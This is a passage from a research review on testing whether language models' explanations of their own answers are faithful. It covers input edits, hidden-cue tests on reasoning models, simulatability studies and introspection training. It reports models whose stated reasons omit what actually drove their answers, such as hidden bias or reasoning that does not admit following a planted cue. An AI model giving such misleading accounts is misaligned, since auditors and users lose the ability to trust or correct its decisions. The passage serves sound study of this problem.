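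One item paired a caption about a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit", and the model labelled the pair "neutral". When the editor changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model changed its label to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", with no mention of the colour.

The researchers combined the editor's insertions with random adjectives and adverbs. For one model, these changed the label on 67% of e-SNLI items, and the explanation omitted the inserted word in 55% of those cases, or 37% of all items. Across four types of model, the share of all items with such an omission was 31 to 37% on e-SNLI, 49 to 59% on commonsense questions, and 43 to 52% when the task was to pick the nonsensical sentence from a pair. These figures depend on how many positions and words are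 tried, and trying more would probably raise them, so they don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall.

The test assumes that the inserted word is the reason for the new label. The word could instead have shifted the model's focus to another part of the text, though Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare. An explanation can also pass the test simply by repeating the entire message, which always includes the inserted word.

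A label can also change by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that alter the input don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same prompt can produce different labels and explanations on different runs. Suppose a model labels a message "complaint" on 90% of runs, and a tester tries 16 insertions that have no effect on that rate. The probability that at least one of the altered messages gets a different label is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The tester can avoid this by having the model always give its most probable label, or by running each version many times and comparing how often each label appears.

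### Rebuilding the item from the stated reasons

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the label. If a model picks "i drove my computer to the gas station" as the nonsensical sentence because "you can't drive a computer", the tester can replace the sensible sentence with that explanation. The model then chooses between the sentence about driving and its own explanation, and it should pick the sentence about driving again. Between 23 and 40% of explanations failed this test, depending on the type of model.

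Most e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers took X and Y as a new pair of sentences and checked whether the model gave it the original label. They could test only 39 to 45% of items this way, because X and Y both had to be sentences with a subject and a verb. In the paper's results table, 8 to 10% of all explanations failed the check, or roughly a fifth of those tested, but the text gives a maximum of 14%.

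In one failure, the original sentence described people having a chat before going into the work building. The model labelled the sentence pair "neutral" and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment". The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the neutral label, which may have depended on the mention of the work building.

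A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If a model labels the bare sentence "The kettle leaks" as a complaint, mentioning a leak is enough to produce that label, but the model may still have based its label for the original message on the order number. The method also needs new rules for each kind of task, and the researchers couldn't find any for the commonsense questions.

### Changing one concept at a time

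Explanations usually refer to concepts such as a person's age or experience, which may take several words to describe. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore changed whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to say whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

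To apply this idea to a whole dataset, a second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question and writes versions in which one concept is missing or has a different value. The model under test answers every version 50 times. If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) is its probability after an edit, the effect of the edit is

effect = Σ_y p′(y) log [p′(y) / p(y)]

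The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the effect of each edit and is zero when the edit makes no difference. A concept's effect is the average over its edits. GPT-4o also judges how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the concepts' effects, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose that removing the order number from a message lowers the probability of "complaint" from 0.9 to 0.3. With natural logarithms, the effect is 0.3 log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. Removing the leaking kettle lowers the probability only to 0.85, so its effect is about 0.01. If the explanations always cite the kettle and never the order number, the correlation between effect and citation is −1. Siegel and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar correlation for inserted words. Using a correlation means that an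 explanation gains no advantage by repeating the whole message.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% probability of containing the true score under the statistical model.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
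| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the patterns behind the scores are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Yet changing their actions had an effect of only 0.03, while changing their wealth, which the explanations never mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. With no information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model decline to judge when the question included the men's social status.

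GPT-3.5 had the highest score on these questions, but its explanations more often hid social bias, which may do more harm than hiding the effect of safety training. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but almost always cited her vital signs and refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

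Scores for single questions should be read with caution. In the bake sale question, all three concepts had the same effect on Claude to two decimal places, 0.03, so there was almost no difference between them for the explanations to match. Claude still scored 0.45, presumably because the statistical method uses information from other questions, and the interval ran from −0.18 to 1.00.

Changing one concept at a time can also miss a real reason. If a message reports both a leaking kettle and a late parcel, and either is enough to make it a complaint, removing one doesn't change the classification. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that single changes don't test whether explanations capture how concepts interact. When they applied the method to breast cancer records,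 they also found that it produced medically inconsistent patients. They instead take the altered items from real data and measure how well an observer predicts the model's answers.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the explanation

In a hidden-cue test, the tester adds something to the input that they expect to sway the answer. In the best-known early version, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues let models reason in writing before answering. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, one cue was a remark suggesting a particular answer, and another was a set of example questions to which the answer was always A. If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, the reasoning counted as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues also took questions from an existing test of social stereotypes and added weak evidence that could favour either of the two people in the question. They found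 explanations that hid social bias. Matton and colleagues later used the same adapted questions.

By 2025, developers were training *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) concluded that this reasoning is not always faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports hidden-cue results for 12 such models. The reasoning counted as faithful in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a cue had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

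Those figures come from having the model Sonnet judge the reasoning. A two-stage judging procedure gave an average of 82.6% and reversed the order of some models. Sonnet rated OLMo-3.1-32B-Think more faithful than the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think (81.0% against 56.9%), but the two-stage procedure rated it less faithful (71.9% against 80.2%). It is therefore hard to say exactly how often reasoning models admit to following a cue, or which model does so most. The evidence that they often fail to admit it is stronger, since many such cases appeared under both procedures.

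Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the cue, and shouldn't be expected to report it in that case. This matters for judging whether the model is concealing something. But for an auditor who wants to know what caused the label, an explanation that omits the cue is incomplete even if the model didn't recognise it.

A more serious problem is that the test only works on models that follow the cues. Mayne and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such weaknesses disappear as models become more capable, which they call the "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. If a cue changes only 20 answers in 1,000, the tester has only 20 explanations to judge, and a measured rate of 70% could be wrong by about 20 points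 either way. Those 20 answers may also be unrepresentative of the other 980.

*Lie to Me* found thousands of influenced answers, so the signal had not vanished from all reasoning models by 2026. But the objection still limits what a good result can mean. If a model ignores every planted cue, the test shows that it resists those cues but doesn't measure whether its ordinary explanations are faithful.

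### Asking the model to change its own label

A tester can also ask the model what change to the input would have led to a different label, make that change, and run the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the edits models suggest are *valid*, meaning that they change the label, and *minimal*, meaning that no smaller edit would change it. In the paper's example, a model classifies a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and would switch to low risk at 110. An edit to 80 is valid but not minimal, and is much less informative than an edit to 110.

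To tell which edit is the smallest that changes a label, a researcher has to know which items the model labels differently. Mayne and colleagues so built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features, such as a person's age and education. Each dataset had between 1,600 and 1,936 items. They had seven models label every item and then asked each model for edits. They submitted each edited item in a new conversation so that the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

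When the prompt asked only for edits that changed the label, the edits were usually valid but far too large. On the task of predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, 97% were valid on average. All of o3's edits were valid on all three datasets, but on heart disease they overshot the nearest successful edit by half the maximum distance between two items. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the edits were minimal.

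When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually made edits too small to change the classification. Validity on the income task fell to 36%. The share of edits that were both valid and minimal rose to 14.9% on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91% of one model's failed edits still failed under every wording, so the failures were not due to shifting labels. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four items, so the notion of distance was not too difficult either. The researchers read 30 samples of another model's reasoning and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

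This is good evidence that the models couldn't identify the points where their own labels change, even with only two to four features. It doesn't show that their ordinary explanations are false, because a model could correctly list blood pressure as something that affected its answer even if it couldn't identify 110 as the threshold.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) show in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* why a revised input needs to be tested in a new conversation. They asked seven models to revise school mathematics problems so that the model's answer would be a given number. Mistral-Small-24B never gave the intended answer to its revised problems in a new conversation, but it did so 86% of the time when the original exchange was still in the prompt, probably because the prompt contained the number. The models did better at reversing the verdict of film reviews.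 Six of the seven succeeded at least 84% of the time, though their valid edits typically changed much of the text.

### Asking the model to quote its evidence

A moderator checking a model's decision may find a quotation more useful than an explanation in the model's own words. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives an invented example in which a model removes a comment as a personal attack because it contains a swear word. The quoted comment shows that the writer was praising a barbecue.

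They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five datasets, including one of Wikipedia discussion comments that may contain personal attacks. People had marked the words that made a comment an attack. On 300 of these comments, GPT-4 always quoted the text accurately, and Gemini failed to do so on 4.3%. GPT-4's quotations matched the marked words with an F1 of 0.85 when its label was correct and 0.15 when the label was wrong. Gemini's figures were almost the same.

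A quotation that poorly matches the words people marked is therefore a useful warning of a wrong label, but the size of the gap in matching between right and wrong labels is misleading. People marked no words in harmless comments, so if a model mistakes one for an attack and quotes part of it, the quotation cannot match anything. Wrong labels tended to come with extra quotations, and GPT-4 rarely missed words that people had marked.

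Elbakian and Carton also removed the marked words from the comments, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 53%. Its labels therefore depended on words that people consider evidence, but they may not have depended on the words GPT-4 quoted. The researchers deliberately did not study that question. A tester could do so by deleting the model's quotations and checking whether the label changes more often than when random passages of the same length are deleted.

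### Consistency between outputs

All the tests so far compare one output with another, so Parcalabescu and Frank say the tests measure only self-consistency. They also point out that earlier researchers had tried their tests on different models and data, so nobody knew whether the tests agreed.

One study ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 items per task. For one version of Llama 2 on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% in the hidden-cue test to 65% in the word-insertion test. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the hidden-cue test examined reasoning the model wrote before answering, while the word-insertion test examined explanations it wrote afterwards.

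Word insertion and input rebuilding both test explanations written after the answer, so comparing them is fairer. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test for six of the 11 models when the task was to find the nonsensical sentence.

| Model | Word insertion | Input rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75 | 76 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 86 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 75 | 48 |
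| Falcon 7B | 22 | 95 |
| Falcon 40B | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 35 | 100 |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but someone who chose a model using one test would often have chosen a different model using the other. The tests are supposed to detect different kinds of unfaithfulness. Word insertion detects explanations that omit a cause, and rebuilding detects explanations whose reasons aren't enough for the label.

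GPT-2, an old and weak model, tends to give the same answer however its input changes, so it gets a perfect score on a test that looks for changed answers. It also passed the hidden-cue test 100% of the time on e-SNLI. A pass rate over all items can therefore rise because a model ignores the changes. *Lie to Me* avoids this problem by counting only answers that the cue influenced.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't need specially edited inputs. It estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an output by hiding different combinations of parts and averaging the change in the output's probability. It does this separately for the answer and the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. Suppose the kettle and the order number account for 20% and 80% of the influence on a label, but 90% and 10% of the influence on its explanation. The similarity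 between the two sets is then about 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical proportions.

CC-SHAP scores were mostly close to zero, but chat models tended to score higher than their base versions. CC-SHAP agreed with the word insertion test more often than with any other test. It also varied less between runs than the existing tests, though it took about four minutes per item. Parcalabescu and Frank regard CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency. It doesn't account for what an explanation means, even though two explanations can depend on the same words and make opposite claims about them.

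### Comparing explanations with internal representations

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's activations to test whether the concepts in its explanation affect its label. A second model extracts the concepts from the explanation. The researchers represent each concept by the difference between the first model's average activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it. They gradually subtract this difference from the activations while the model labels the item. A concept counts as important if the subtraction has a statistically significant effect on the probability of the label. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that are important.

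For correctly labelled news articles, the average score was 55% for the smallest Gemma 2 model, 96% for the middle one and 74% for the largest. For legal documents, the three Gemma models scored between 53% and 59%, while Mistral 7B scored 95%. Scores were usually higher for correct labels than for wrong ones, but larger models did not consistently score higher.

NeuroFaith tests the model's computation more directly than a comparison of outputs does, but it checks only the concepts that the explanation names. If a model relies mainly on the order number and slightly on the faulty kettle, an explanation that mentions only the kettle gets a perfect score. Word insertion could reveal that omission. NeuroFaith also works only for concepts that researchers have listed in advance and can detect in the activations, and subtracting one concept may disturb others.

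Finding out which test is best requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tries to create them by editing a model and then pairing an explanation that should be faithful to the edited model with one that shouldn't. A good test should score the faithful one higher. Bhan and colleagues used this idea to compare tests and report that NeuroFaith did better than word insertion and a measure similar to CC-SHAP in six of nine settings.

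However, the edits don't always work. *A Causal Lens* checks them by measuring whether the edited model assigns a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. The model nearly always did for fact-checking, but did so less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the edits conflicted with widely known facts. Where an edit failed, a test that picks the "wrong" explanation may have correctly identified the more faithful one.

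## Predicting a model's labels from its explanations

If an explanation correctly describes how a model chooses its labels, reading it should help someone predict the labels the model gives to other items. Researchers call this property *simulatability*. In the usual test, an observer sees an item, the labelling model's answer and its explanation, and predicts the model's answer for a related item, called a counterfactual. Researchers check the prediction by running the model on the counterfactual. The observer can be a person or another model, and does the same job as an executor, except that the only aim is to match the labelling model's answers, including its mistakes.

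Label leakage, which the leakage-adjusted score corrects for, is less of a problem here. The explanation may give away the label of the first item, but the observer has to predict the label of the second.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to free-form explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

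The researchers scored explanations in two ways. *Precision* is the share of related questions on which the observer's inference matches the model's answer. *Generality* is how varied those questions are, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs of them. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". Precision alone would favour explanations that apply only to near copies of the original question.

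Both scores exclude questions for which the explanation implies no answer, but people disagree about which questions those are. For example, one model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer on whether turtles can outlive sharks, because the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer, and to use their own knowledge only for what the explanation leaves out.

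Agreement between annotators was moderate on general knowledge questions, with a kappa of 0.50, and lower, at 0.27, when the model's task was to choose the reply that people would prefer. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggested that a model could replace them.

Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially better than those written afterwards. To check the method, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make their answers easier to predict.

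A score of 80% is hard to judge because an observer who knows the facts can often predict a capable model's answer without any explanation. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers also have to test the observer without it.

### The gain from having the explanation

Mayne and colleagues do this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The observer always sees the first item and the model's answer to it. It predicts the answer to the related item once without the explanation and once with it. If a₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, the simulatability gain is a₁ − a₀. The *normalised simulatability gain* divides this by the largest gain possible:

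NSG = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

In the example of the hundred customer messages, the executor matched the labelling model on 86 when it had the rule. Suppose it would have matched on 80 without the rule. The gain is then 6 messages out of a possible 20, so the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, or 30%. An executor that improved from 50 to 65 would get the same score, although its net gain would be 15 messages instead of 6. A negative score means that the explanation made predictions worse. The score is unstable when the executor already matches nearly all the labels without the rule, because one message can then change it a lot. For example, an improvement from 96 to 97 gives a score of 25%.

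Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, each with a yes-or-no question or a choice between two actions. Six datasets involved predicting heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the outcome of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh posed moral dilemmas about a car and pedestrians. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of items. In the six prediction datasets, the second item in a pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Unlike a hidden-cue test, this test works on models that ignore planted cues.

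The study covered 18 models and used five models as observers, four of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped the observers. The score ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The table shows results for six of the models. Its last column shows how often all five observers were wrong when they had the explanation.

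| Labelling model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | All observers wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

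Very small models explained their labels badly, but above a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

The explanations are less useful as rules for a whole dataset than these scores might suggest. Even with the explanation, observers mispredicted the model's label for about a fifth of items that closely resembled the explained item. Qwen 3 32B's score fell when the two items could differ in up to three features, and fell again when they could differ in up to five. An explanation of why one patient probably has heart disease helps predict the model's labels for similar patients, but is much less helpful for other patients.

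Scores also varied widely between tasks. Across all models, the score was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored −30.4%, which means observers would have predicted its labels better without its explanations.

### What limits the score

Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict that the model would change its answer when it didn't. The observer gpt-oss-20b made this mistake on 35% of the items where the answer stayed the same when it had no explanation, and on 18% when it had one. The two strongest observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made the mistake less often even without explanations. They gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

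This difference remains after normalising. The normalised scores from the same figures are 23% to 24% for the two strong observers and 33% to 36% for the others, though the strong ones made far fewer predictions. A better observer might therefore gain less. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their observers were not the best available, but point out that a more capable one might also learn more from an explanation.

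The labelling model's answers can vary between runs, which also limits how well they can be predicted. To measure this limit, the researchers had two models answer every related question many times. Always predicting the model's most common answer to each question would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the real scores were 35.6% and 34.9%.

The explanations therefore provided less than half of the possible help. Inconsistent answers account for about a third of Qwen's distance from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. A fully faithful explanation would also indicate that the model might have answered differently, but the researchers never saw one that did.

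### Explanations that mislead

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. Its explanation, which did not mention gender, was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the principle would again have meant going straight on, but GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the four men. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong action. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

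Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Most of the larger models were between 6% and 8%.

The name is a little too strong, because the figure includes every case in which all the observers were wrong with the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some of these cases may be due to a mistaken assumption that the observers shared, or to a model that answers inconsistently. The share of explanations that turned correct predictions into wrong ones must be lower, but we can't tell from the figure by how much.

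The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter for the task. The gender example might suggest that models mainly hide social bias, but that wasn't the general pattern. On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as frequent when radiation therapy differed, but a difference in the degree of malignancy, which influenced the answers most, had no such effect.

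The tasks gave models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question how results like these relate to settings where a model tries to obscure its reasoning, which worry auditors most.

### People as observers

Explanations are often meant for people rather than models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both as readers, using general knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers. They produced follow-up questions in seven ways. Some came from language models, and others made a specific change to the original question, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

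Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker model observer's accuracy by 31.5 points on average and the stronger one's by 15.6. Explanations written before the answer helped about as much. The observers could decline to guess, and doing so probably lowered their scores, since the weaker one scored 40.5% without explanations on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The explanations may therefore have raised accuracy partly by leading the observers to guess more often.

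The 28 human participants had to guess every time, and with the explanations their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each type, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the explanations made them much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. This would be a serious problem for a company whose staff use a model's explanations to decide when to trust its labels.

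The participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail led people away from a correct guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

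Hong and Roth also found that a model observer matched the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance with two possible answers. Chen and colleagues had found much closer agreement, but their annotators judged what an explanation implies, while Hong and Roth's participants guessed what the model would say. Gains measured with model observers, including those in the study of 18 models, may therefore poorly predict how much people would gain.

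### Which explanations help most

A program can also explain a model's answer by describing a *feature attribution* in words. A feature attribution measures how much each part of the input influenced the answer, like the measure CC-SHAP uses. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such descriptions with explanations the models wrote themselves.

Three small open models answered questions about a passage of text, or said that the passage didn't contain the answer. The observer, GPT-5 mini, had to predict a model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the observer's accuracy over 1,204 pairs of questions.

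| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential words, quoted in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Measured influence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

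A quoted sentence was much more useful than the rationale the model wrote after answering, even though the template only pointed to part of a passage the observer already had. Fluency was not a sign of a useful explanation, since most of the benefit disappeared when GPT-4o-mini reworded the measured evidence into a fluent sentence, probably because the new sentence left out detail.

The large gain from reasoning written before the answer doesn't fit the other results very well. Hong and Roth's first study found no such advantage. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen 3 models, whose short final explanations helped observers more than their full reasoning, which was over five times as long.

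The way Hong and Roth chose the questions may explain the difference. Two questions about one passage often concern the same facts, so the reasoning about one can come close to answering the other. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included the fact that the passage didn't mention that office. The observer correctly predicted that the model would respond that there was no answer.

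Llama's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy in predicting Llama's labels by 24.0 points, and in predicting the other two models' labels by 18.2 points on average. A gain for the other models is expected if the reasoning helps mainly by discussing the passage. Much of what the observer learned was therefore about the passage, though some may have been specific to Llama.

### Whether models know something outsiders don't

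The study of 18 models raises the same question. A model's explanations might help predict its labels because they draw on information about its decisions that someone who sees only its inputs and outputs lacks (*privileged access*), or because any sensible explanation would help.

To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families. The difference ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5 and was larger than chance would explain in each case.

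One pair of explanations shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The related item described an employee with more education who had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted the labelling model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

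Still, the other models' explanations provided most of the benefit. For GPT-5, the scores were 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the five families, replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the score with the model's own explanations. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on information that only the labelling model could have.

The remaining few points are weaker evidence of privileged access than they seem, because the other models' explanations weren't about the labelling model. Each model had explained its own answer, and the researchers required only that this answer match the labelling model's answer to the same item. An outside observer trying to explain the labelling model would study hundreds of its labels, look for patterns, and write an explanation based on them. Such an observer might notice that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to time at the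 company. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, but they didn't test an observer who had seen more than one of the model's outputs.

Researchers could run that test with the methods for inferring rules from labelled items. Another model would receive several hundred of the labelling model's labels and write an explanation for each test item. If the labelling model's own explanations helped observers more than the other model's did, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

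The advantage could also arise without the model examining its own decision. Suppose a model learned in training that people with short tenure tend to leave. That association could affect both its prediction and what it writes when someone asks why an employee might leave. Its explanation would then fit its predictions better than another model's explanation would, even if it had no access to how it made this prediction. In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention a related possibility, that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training because such knowledge helps them plan.

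Reasoning models may also have an advantage because their written reasoning is available to them when they explain the answer. This can't account for the whole effect, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce written reasoning and still did slightly better with their own explanations.

### Models predicting their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave the outsider a better chance. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would continue a series of numbers with an even number, or what the second character of their answer would be. Asking about a property of the answer matters because a model that had to give the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and answer as usual.

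Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common response. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts it had not trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of the original model's behaviour. In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17% more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

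Training both models on the same behaviour answers the objection that GPT-4o had too little information about Llama. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another doubt, which is that two models may differ in how well they can learn Llama's behaviour if they learned from different data or tend to learn different patterns from the same data. GPT-4o could therefore do worse even if Llama had no access to its own internal states. A fairer test would compare the labelling model with one as similar to it as possible.

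In another experiment, without a second model for comparison, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to change its behaviour but gave it no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Its predictions followed the new behaviour instead of the old. Facts memorised during the earlier training cannot easily explain this on their own.

Even if a model has this kind of access, it may not be able to explain itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by working out the answer internally and then identifying the property. A labelling model could likewise predict that it would call a message a complaint, yet give the wrong reason, because working out a label doesn't require knowing which part of the message determined it. The method failed when the model had to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't improve results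 on related tasks involving self-awareness.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models can learn to predict their own answers, they might also learn to describe the reasons for them. But nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, so researchers need another source of training examples.

One solution is to train a model to have particular reasons for its decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) studied models fine-tuned to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions. For customer messages, this would mean training a model to give an order number three times as much weight as a leaking kettle, then asking how much weight it gives each. The models could report their weights accurately, and training on such reports made their reports more accurate.

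The improvement extended at least partly to other complex decisions, including ones the researchers had not taught the models to make. Knowing the weights in advance makes a report easy to check. But a model could work out its weights from the examples, as with the rules in the experiments by Sherburn and colleagues, so accurate reports don't by themselves establish privileged access.

Explanations can also come from measurement. Besides fine-tuning a model to describe features, Li and colleagues trained models to describe how internal activations affect one another and how particular words in the input affect the output. The last of these tasks is the closest to explaining a label. The models needed only tens of thousands of training examples and could then answer some new questions of the same kinds.

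Li and colleagues also compared models trained to explain themselves with other models trained to explain them. The self-explaining models generally did better, even when the other models were considerably more capable. This comparison is fairer than swapping explanations because the other models were also trained for the task. But when the task is to interpret a model's activations, a copy of that model has an advantage because it uses the same internal representations. This is privileged access in one sense, but it doesn't resolve Sarkar's doubt about ordinary explanations.

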